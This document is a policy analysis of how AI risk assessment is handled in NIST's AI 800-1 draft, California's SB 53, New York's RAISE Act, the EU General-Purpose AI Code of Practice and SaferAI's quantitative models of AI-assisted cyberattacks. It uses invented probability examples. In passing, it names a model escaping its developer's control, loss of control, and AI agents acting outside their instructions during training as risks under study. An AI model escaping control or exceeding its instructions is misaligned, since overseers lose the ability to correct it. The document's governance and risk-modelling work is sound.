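*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is the guidance closest to a full risk assessment procedure. This second draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, covers deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, such as for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not accidents. The table lists its main steps in order. The last column is not part of the draft.

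| Step | What the developer does | Closest classical technique |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate capabilities | forecasts what the model will be able to do from similar models already in use | none in the catalogue |
| Create threat profiles | describes who might misuse the model, through what chain of tasks, and with what harm | scenario analysis |
| Assess the risk | estimates likelihood and impact compared with tools attackers already have | event tree, Delphi |
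| Plan safeguards | matches safeguards to capabilities in light of costs, benefits and risk tolerance | bow tie, cost/benefit analysis |
| Measure | tests capabilities and red-teams the safeguards | none, but the results can feed an event tree |
| Decide | assesses the remaining risk and releases, modifies or delays | comparison with risk criteria |

The threat profile comes before training. For each task in the chain, the developer notes how far the model's capabilities would help. The institute stresses that harm to the public often requires a whole chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. In the language of fault trees, an AND gate joins the tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes three tasks and that a certain kind of attacker succeeds at them 20%, 10% and 30% of the time, each figure assuming that the earlier tasks succeeded:

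0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006

A model that raises the second figure to 40% raises the product to 0.024. The attacker is now four times as likely to succeed, and the institute calls the increase of 0.018 marginal risk. If the attacker cannot get the equipment for the third task, the model adds no risk. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse similarly says that a model's impact may be limited if it helps overcome technical barriers but not operational ones. Neither that appendix nor the main text tells developers to draw the tree or multiply the figures.

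A developer could get the 10% and the 40% from an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. The institute advises that the study have enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and that their skills match those of the attacker in the threat profile. It also advises that laboratory studies run long enough for several attempts, because people improve a lot after a first failure. Finally, it recommends looking at the best performers, since the average effect can be modest even when the model helped a few people a great deal.

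The appendix on cyber misuse contains the draft's only worked calculation. It estimates how much a capability would increase the current cost of some kind of attack, the baseline. If attackers spend 20% of their time on a task and a model automates it completely, each attack takes 80% as long. They can then make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks, and the misuse risk of that capability is 0.25 × baseline. With a baseline of $2 billion a year, that risk would be $500 million a year.

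The U.S. AI Safety Institute says a model could also increase harm by raising the success rate of attacks or the number of attackers. If these rose by 10% and 20% in the same example, total harm would be 1.25 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.65 times the baseline. This assumes the three effects are independent, and the institute gives reasons why they may not be. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, which would lower the total, while cheaper attacks may attract new attackers, which would raise it. Developers should correct for these effects or use a model that includes them. The same concern about dependence arose with the chatbot's two safeguards, though the draft does not apply it to safeguards.

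For rare and severe attacks, the institute suggests the traditional formula instead, multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. The figures could come from case studies or from combining independent estimates by several experts. The institute also suggests wargaming with experts to find scenarios.

### Delphi by name, the fault tree by reference

Delphi is the only classical method of expert judgement that AI 800-1 names. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute says that consulting experts can include "structured expert elicitation methods, such as the Delphi method". In the same sentence, it advises noting where the experts agree and disagree, which is sensible because a consensus figure alone may not show that the panel was split. The reference to Delphi counts as "offered by name as an example" on the four-part scale of strengths of reference.

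Experts hired by a developer may still lack the information they need. The institute observes that the government knows more about who might attempt an attack and how often, while the developer knows what the model can do. A developer working alone can therefore estimate uplift much better than likelihood.

AI 800-1 does not mention the fault tree, event tree, bow tie or FMEA. The institute recommends considering AI 800-1's objectives alongside SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to information security risk assessment, which is much more explicit about methods. SP 800-30 distinguishes quantitative, qualitative and semi-quantitative assessment, and names fault trees and attack trees as ways to build scenarios from individual events. An attack tree is a fault tree in which the causes are an adversary's actions. A reader of AI 800-1 can therefore reach the fault tree by following one reference, while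 a reader of ISO/IEC 23894 must follow at least two.

SP 800-30 also contains ready-made scales. An assessor rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, judges how likely an attack is and how likely it is to cause harm, and then reads the risk from a five-by-five table of likelihood and impact. In the example table, an event with very low likelihood and very high impact is low risk. NIST offers the scales as a starting point for organisations to adapt. This table would need adapting for AI, because an organisation that used it unchanged could rate an unlikely catastrophe as low risk.

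The cyber appendix cites SP 800-30 again, together with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for quantifying cyber risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that FAIR breaks risk down into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be, then combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. The paper argues that FAIR and similar methods assume human attackers with fairly stable habits, and cannot trace how a particular AI capability opens a particular route of attack. The institute is also cautious, noting that existing frameworks mainly deal with risks to an organisation, while AI 800-1 is about harm to the public.

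### Risk tolerance and the decision to release

AI 800-1 is weakest on how much risk is acceptable. It recommends that developers consider misuse risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" and document why the risks of a release fell within them, but it suggests no tolerance level and includes no step for setting one. A developer would have to go back to the Map function of the AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for a documented tolerance but does not specify what it should be.

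The advice on the release decision is more useful. The institute advises developers to assess the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and to consider changing or delaying the release if they cannot manage that risk adequately. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the anticipated real-world risk, because attackers will learn more about misusing the model after its release. The margin should be larger when the risk is more severe or less certain. In the chatbot example, covering the overlooked shared cause would have taken a sevenfold margin. The draft gives no method for sizing the margin.

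The draft also recommends that developers keep a comparison of past risk assessments with what happened once similar models were in use, where they can get the information. Few of its other recommendations would help as much in checking whether the estimates are any good. IEC 31010 treats such a comparison as part of verification.

These practices are all optional. The institute calls them non-exhaustive examples and accepts alternatives, ideally with an explanation of why they work at least as well.

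### NIST in late 2026

NIST accepted comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until 15 March 2025 (NIST, 2025), and no final version appears to have been published. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post that was later updated, described the draft as still active in August 2025. The draft has lost part of its legal basis, because NIST wrote it partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft's release.

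The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

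The centre's independence and output are in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), from the same Associated Press investigation, added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Sixteen days later, the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The subject is well chosen, since AI 800-1 depends above all on developers measuring uplift.

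NIST's other recent work mostly concerns testing, security and incidents. In October 2026 NIST's CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). The practices range from preparation to public reporting, and focus more on handling incidents than on estimating their likelihood. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for designing tests of AI systems, open for comment until 6 October. Another draft, announced in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), covers technology risk in general. It aims to help organisations quantify "risk scenarios", mainly risks to the organisation itself, in financial, mission and reputational terms.

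The White House has its own testing framework for the most capable models, which is also voluntary. It finalised the text in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

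SB 53 does not name a risk assessment technique, and Jackson and colleagues list it among the rules that leave assessment methods largely undefined. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but does not specify which ones. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, neither of which mentions fault trees.

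The definition of catastrophic risk is more precise, and looks rather like the top of a fault tree. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
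- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the model's developer or user.

An analyst could put the incident at the top and join the three with an OR gate. The law specifies a severity but not a probability. If the calculated probability were 1 in 10,000 a year, the analyst would still have to decide whether that was "material".

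SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harms that NIST's guidance covers. In the worked example from AI 800-1, a model saves human attackers time, and losses grow by a quarter across many attacks. This would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if the extra losses ran to billions of dollars, because humans direct the attacks and no single attack has to cause $1 billion in damage. A developer that assesses only the risks the statute defines could miss it. However, SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, which is close to NIST's idea of marginal risk.

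A technique can still become binding under SB 53 if the developer writes it into its own framework. A developer that promises a fault tree for each threat and does not produce one has broken the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise only something vague, such as "appropriate risk modelling", which carries much less legal risk.

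### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In both states, the duty to publish a framework does not specify which assessment method developers must use.

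Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds independent audits. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

How much those audits can reveal about risk assessment will depend on the criteria the auditors use. If they mainly use the developer's own framework, they could check whether the developer carried out the promised assessments, finished them before release, and applied its thresholds as written. They could also redo the calculations. Most of these checks would count as verification under IEC 31010.

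Validation would be harder. An auditor might notice that a developer had overlooked a weakness shared by two safeguards. This would breach the developer's framework if the developer had committed in it to examining common causes. If the developer had committed only to assessing the safeguards, the auditor could object to the analysis but would struggle to show that the developer had broken its own rules.

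## Systemic risk modelling in the EU Code of Practice

EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) sets out one way to do so. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to modelling those risks with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. No measure in the chapter mentions fault trees, bow ties, FMEA or the Delphi technique. The amount of analysis the Code requires therefore depends largely on how the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, interprets "state-of-the-art".

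### Article 55 and the Code's signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is the company that places a model on the market. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can do widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1), quoted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Article 55(1) contains no technique from the IEC 31010 catalogue.

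Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission calls it an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show how it complies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to compliance for the duties that chapter covers. The Code also informs the Commission's assessment of alternative approaches used by providers that have not signed it, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026).

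In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not listed. That chapter applies only to providers with systemic risk duties. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of these, so the chapter may have no practical effect yet for many of the smaller signatories.

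The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which followed a year later, include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### From scenario to release decision

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The steps follow an order similar to that of ISO 31000. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. The table lists the measures relevant to risk assessment techniques, taken from the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table's last column applies the four strengths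 of reference.

| Measure | What the signatory must do | Techniques in the text | Strength of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | write scenarios for each systemic risk | scenarios | required by name |
| 3.1 | gather information that does not depend on one model | expert interviews or panels, surveys, trend forecasting | offered as examples |
| 3.3 | model each systemic risk | none | fault tree, event tree, bow tie, Bayesian network: not mentioned |
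| 3.4 | estimate probability and severity | risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution | offered as examples |
| 4.1 | judge the risk against acceptance criteria, with a safety margin | capability tiers | required, but not a classical technique |
| 1.1 | estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | aggregate forecasts, surveys | offered as examples |
| 9.2 | explain serious incidents | root cause analysis | required by name |

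Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it must write scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. The glossary requires only that the risk might materialise in a scenario, so a single paragraph could qualify. The scenarios also affect testing, because testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. A signatory that describes only lone amateurs therefore sets a lower minimum standard for its tests than one that includes a well-funded criminal group, although the testing must also be state of the art.

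The expert panels in Measure 3.1 are less strictly defined than Delphi. A one-hour discussion among three specialists would count as a panel, even if it produced no numerical estimate. The measure also lists forecasting of trends, such as those in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. This helps a provider judge how quickly a risk might grow, but not how large it is today.

The least obvious gap in the procedure is that no measure explains how to use a risk estimate to decide whether a model has reached a risk tier. For the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may add risk estimates to the definitions but do not have to. A cyber tier might read "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help". The estimate under Measure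 3.4 covers the probability and severity of harm. Signatories must take it into account, but an estimated 8% chance of a blackout does not by itself show whether a model has reached that cyber tier. A provider could produce an excellent estimate and still base its decision almost entirely on test scores.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement is firmer than NIST's advice in AI 800-1.

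Signatories must build in a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, attackers getting around safeguards, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Including past accuracy is useful because it means a provider whose earlier estimates proved too low should widen its margin. Like AI 800-1, the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. No measure requires signatories to examine whether one weakness could defeat several safeguards together, although they must test safeguards against attack, which might reveal such a weakness.

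Measure 1.1 also requires forecasting. In the safety framework that the Code requires, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. A Delphi study among several companies would suit this measure well, since each company knows its own plans better than those of its rivals.

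Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe the results of its risk modelling in a Model Report, which must also give its estimates, explain its assumptions about use, and compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when its abilities are fully drawn out. The AI Office receives this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify why the risks are acceptable but need not contain the risk modelling, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the analysis behind the justification.

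The public sees less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information, so a published account with little detail is weak evidence that the analysis was superficial.

Root cause analysis, listed in the first edition of IEC 31010, is the only classical technique that the Code requires by name. After a serious incident, the signatory must trace which model outputs led to it, which inputs produced them, and which safeguards failed or were circumvented. The signatory can leave this analysis out of the first report, due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, but must include it in the final report, due no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. Before release, the Code leaves the choice of method open, so signatories need not use a fault tree, which would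 similarly work backwards from an unwanted event that has not happened yet.

### What "state of the art" requires

Measure 3.3, which is three lines long, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods, build on their scenarios, and take into account the information they have gathered. How much this demands of them depends almost entirely on two definitions in the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter.

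The glossary defines systemic risk modelling as a "structured process aimed at specifying pathways" through which a risk might materialise. A list of worries does not meet this definition, but a bow-tie diagram or fault tree does, even without numbers, because probabilities first appear in Measure 3.4. The plural "pathways" suggests more than one route to harm, though three separate chains of events with no branches would also satisfy the wording.

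The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept at the time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company therefore cannot show that its method is state of the art by pointing out that its competitors use it too. If every signatory used a simple risk matrix and considered it the best method available, a company that made this argument would have shown only that it followed best practice.

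It is less clear which methods would meet the higher standard. Fault trees are decades old and hardly at the forefront of safety engineering, but a careful fault tree for AI-assisted cyberattacks could be well ahead of what most providers do. Researchers have also published quantitative scenario models of such attacks, which can reasonably be considered at the forefront of "relevant research". The glossary does not specify whether a method counts as soon as it is published or only once someone has shown that it works.

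Three recitals, the introductory principles that guide interpretation, are in slight tension. One accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Another recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The third requires every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which should count against reading Measure 3.3 as a formality.

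Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that relies on a method as state of the art must also keep a record of its reasons and give it to the AI Office on request. This is probably the regulator's most useful tool, because the provider has to explain why it chose the method and cannot just say that others use it.

The Code gives far more detail on testing models than on modelling risks. Its appendix on model evaluations covers validity, reproducibility, testers' qualifications and the time they need, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Companies must usually have independent external evaluators test the model as well. The Code sets no comparable requirements for risk modelling (Measure 3.3) or risk estimation (Measure 3.4). A company could have outside specialists spend a month measuring what its model can do, then let one employee decide from their findings that a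 harm is "unlikely". The internal assurance staff whom the Code also requires might object, but they would have few written criteria to support their objection.

### Possible submissions for cyber offence

The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. For example, a provider might assess whether criminals could use its model to black out a region by attacking an electricity distributor. The figures below are invented.

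At a minimum, the provider might submit a one-page story in which a gang uses the model to find a flaw in the distributor's remote-access software, gets in, and cuts off the power for a day. The provider rates the risk "moderate". The rating is the part of the submission most likely to comply, because Measure 3.4 gives "moderate" as an example of an acceptable risk score. The story is a scenario under Measure 2.2, but Measure 3.3 requires modelling that builds on scenarios, and the submission contains only one pathway and no structured process. The provider must also estimate both probability and severity by a state-of-the-art method, and a one-word rating with no reasoning does not show that it estimated either. On a fair reading, this submission fails unless the provider has better work that it did not submit.

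A bow tie analysis would be a real improvement. The provider would draw three ways into the network (an unknown software flaw, a stolen password, a deceptive email), mark the safeguards on each, and trace consequences ranging from a brief outage to a hospital losing power. It would then report "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", a format the Code also offers as an example. This submission would show the pathways, but whether a bow tie is state of the art is debatable. "Unlikely" also has no stated period or population, which IEC 31010 calls for and the Code does not. Most disputes over Measure 3.3 would probably concern submissions like this one.

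Now let the provider add numbers. Without the model, a gang gets into the office network in 30% of attempts, moves from there to the control system in 10% of cases, and then manages to cause a blackout in 20%:

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006

With the model's abilities fully drawn out and no safeguards, the first two figures rise to 50% and 20%, and the product to 0.020. With safeguards in place they are 35% and 12%, and the product is 0.0084. If gangs make ten independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one blackout is:

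- without the model: 1 − (1 − 0.006)^10 ≈ 6%
- with the model and no safeguards: 1 − (1 − 0.020)^10 ≈ 18%
- with the model and its safeguards: 1 − (1 − 0.0084)^10 ≈ 8%

Measure 7.3 requires a comparison of the second and third figures. Unfortunately, no measure expressly requires the first, and without it nobody can tell that the safeguards remove most of the risk the model adds. The provider could report the result as a quantitative matrix, say "5–15%" by "€50 million–€2 billion", again following one of the Code's examples. The calculation can also show the effect of dependence between safeguards. If half the attempts use a disguise that defeats every safeguard, the 8% becomes 13%.

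Finally, the provider could replace the single figures with ranges obtained from experts through structured elicitation, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. For the model with its safeguards, the result might be a 92% chance of no blackout in a given year, a 6% chance of damage below €100 million, a 1.5% chance of damage between €100 million and €1 billion, and a 0.5% chance of greater damage. A regulator worried about catastrophe would look first at the 0.5%, which the matrix does not show separately because it falls within a wide band.

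The simulation has the best claim to be state of the art, but its format alone does not make it so. It would deserve less trust than the bow tie if its inputs were hurried guesses by two employees. The Code allows all of these formats, so the AI Office can judge a submission only by examining the method used to produce it.

### How the text changed between drafts

The EU AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The feedback form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), shows that the draft's risk assessment part already had separate measures for identifying and analysing risks. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that it called for evidence including literature reviews and forecasts of general trends. Both remain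 as examples in Measure 3.1.

The second draft, five weeks later, is the most instructive one to set beside the final text.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | an example of a rigorous method | required for every identified systemic risk |
| Where methods come from | existing standards, especially European harmonised ones, or recognised best practice in risk management | no source given for risk modelling |
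| State of the art | for model evaluations, what most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best | the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
| Risk tiers | capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a mixture, with one tier marked unacceptable | capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition |
| Percentage targets | suggested, for example 80% of evaluations for the highest tier to be state of the art | none |

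Like the final text, the second draft's measures on risk analysis and estimation did not name fault trees, bow ties or FMEA. But the second draft, published in December 2024, called for analysis techniques to be state of the art, "such as by drawing from existing standards". A provider following that advice might well have arrived at the IEC 31010 catalogue. The final text dropped this link and says only, in a recital, that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where those cover the chapter's provisions. On the four-part scale, the fault tree therefore went from "reached through another document" to "not mentioned", although it only just met the first rating because the draft did not name a standard. The loss is smaller than it looks, because prEN 18228, the obvious standard to draw on, is unfinished and does not cover models.

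The Code became stricter about risk modelling, which was at first one option among several but was mandatory in the final version. The change came at some point between December and July. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on which participants could comment until 30 March, appeared during that period.

The new definition of the state of the art is also harder to apply, because "the forefront" does not identify whose opinion counts. The December version applied only to model evaluations, but it referred to AI safety researchers, whom one could in principle survey. The drafters also gave examples of what fell short, such as benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum.

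### The dispute over leaving methods open

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that the Code gives providers too much freedom. Its report on biological risk finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office struggles to compare evaluations from different providers. The Office also has little information on how companies respond to worrying findings before and after release.

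The complaint should apply even more to risk modelling, because the Code says much less about it than about evaluations. Two providers could both report a cyber risk as "unlikely" with "high" severity, when one means a 1% chance of a blackout each year and the other means a 15% chance over the life of the model. The Code permits this format, and the AI Office would learn of the difference only by asking.

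In December 2024, the drafters said they wanted to stay close to existing risk management standards while avoiding "an overly fixed process" unsuited to general-purpose models, and to leave providers free to adopt better practices as these appeared. This reasoning has considerable merit. If the Code had required fault trees, providers would have drawn them even for risks such as mass manipulation, where the top event is hard to define. They might also have done no further analysis once they had met the requirement. The IEC's caution about very novel problems supports the drafters' approach.

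The reply is a good argument against making one technique compulsory, but it does not explain why Measure 3.3 has no examples. The Code lists eight kinds of method for gathering information, eight for evaluating models and eleven for monitoring them after release, without requiring any particular one. Measure 3.3 could likewise have mentioned fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks as examples of risk modelling without locking providers into them. Providers would then have known what sort of work the drafters had in mind, and a one-page story would have been harder to defend as risk modelling.

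GovAI's own proposals suggest a way around the dispute. Its five priorities include reporting biological uplift in a standard format and linking each capability threshold to a named response, but not a compulsory modelling technique. A standard format for cyber offence could specify the period, population and baseline, and let providers choose how to model the risk and calculate the figures. That would remove most of the ambiguity in "unlikely" with little harm to innovation. GovAI notes that some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

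An open standard such as "state of the art" also requires the Commission to keep up with the research, or the better-prepared providers will in practice decide what it means. In the statement that opens the Safety and Security chapter, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit, an AI safety unit of 100 people, regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and continuing guidance on how to comply.

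### Guidance and enforcement up to December 2026

Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office presented ways to support risk assessment by analysing how people use a released model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such data could replace some of the guesses in a risk model. For example, usage logs might show how many requests conceal a harmful purpose, though they contain little information about attackers who use other companies' models.

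The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in providers' safety frameworks, where the term has a different meaning than in AI 800-1. These clauses allow a provider to proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A broad clause could make the acceptance criteria in Measure 4.1 ineffective, since a provider could find a risk unacceptable and proceed anyway.

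In July, OpenAI explained how its practices align with the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. A request for information is not a finding of a breach, and no public decision appears to have tested whether a provider's risk modelling was state of the art.

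The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is the most detailed official reading of any part of the chapter. It interprets Commitment 8, on who is responsible for risk inside a company, from its wording, context and purpose. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers priorities and a checklist. No such report appears to exist for risk modelling, though the same approach would suit Measure 3.3 well. Comparing how other safety-critical industries specify pathways to harm would quickly lead to fault trees and bow ties.

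The AI Office has given more attention to model testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers, and its *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop on evaluations of models with systemic risk. Both workshops will help providers measure what a model can do, but each provider still has to work out how to turn those measurements into a probability of harm.

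## Quantified scenario models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art risk modelling but gives no example of it. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has published the most complete attempt so far. Its three papers from December 2025 review the classical techniques, adapt them into a method for general-purpose AI, and apply that method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team considers its numbers too uncertain to base decisions on, but published them so that experts could dispute specific figures, which is hard to do with a rating of "moderate".

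### A six-step method

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to adapt fault trees, event trees, FMEA, bow ties and Bayesian networks to AI, along with STPA, which IEC 31010 leaves out. It defines risk modelling as combining two activities, building scenarios that lead from a source of risk to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. According to the paper, published work on AI rarely combines the two. Most published estimates measure what a model can do, and a test score is only an input to a risk model. A model that does well at hacking exercises could help an attacker, but its score doesn't measure how many attackers there are, whom they would target or how much the damage would cost.

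The same paper compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees, which exclude certain events by design. AI developers can hardly offer such guarantees, because they train their models instead of specifying them part by part. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI that engineers can prove safe. Until such AI exists, developers have to rely mostly on probabilistic assessment.

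Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, provide the method. For deliberate misuse, it rests on one formula:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They fill in the formula in six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities for cyber risk alone, so the team keeps those that are realistic, have happened often and seem likely to change with AI.
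2. Build each scenario by splitting the probability of success into separate stages of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents, and have an expert review the figures. To test this review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor. In practice this means a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
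5. Ask experts, or language models playing experts, what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

Step 2 requires the most judgement. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and show where an attack is most likely to fail. But splitting the question of whether a group would "get in" into named routes leaves out any routes that nobody has listed, which an expert answering the broader question could allow for.

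The team links the stages with the AND and OR gates of a fault tree and adds a third gate, CHOICE, for attackers who can try only one route. In an invented example, a software flaw gets an attacker in 30% of the time and a deceptive email does so 20% of the time. An attacker who can try both independently succeeds 44% of the time. But if a failed first try would expose the attacker, they must choose one route and will succeed at most 30% of the time.

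### Nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They considered attack trees, the version of the fault tree named in NIST's older guide, but rejected them because a tree has to describe a particular network, which would not represent other networks, and few data exist at that level of detail. Instead, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or spreading through a network. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, so each model is close to one long AND gate, with branches only inside some of the stages.

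| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with the best AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| amateur with up to $1,000 | phishing, then redirecting invoice payments | higher (largest increase) |
| one to three criminals with about $10,000 | data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | higher |
| one to three criminals with about $10,000 | phishing for passwords to sell | higher |
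| about ten professionals with up to $1 million | flooding a company's servers with traffic | higher |
| about ten criminals with about $1 million | ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | higher |
| about ten criminals with about $1 million | ransomware against a large company | lower |
| leading cyber-capable institution | sabotage of a regional electricity distributor | higher |
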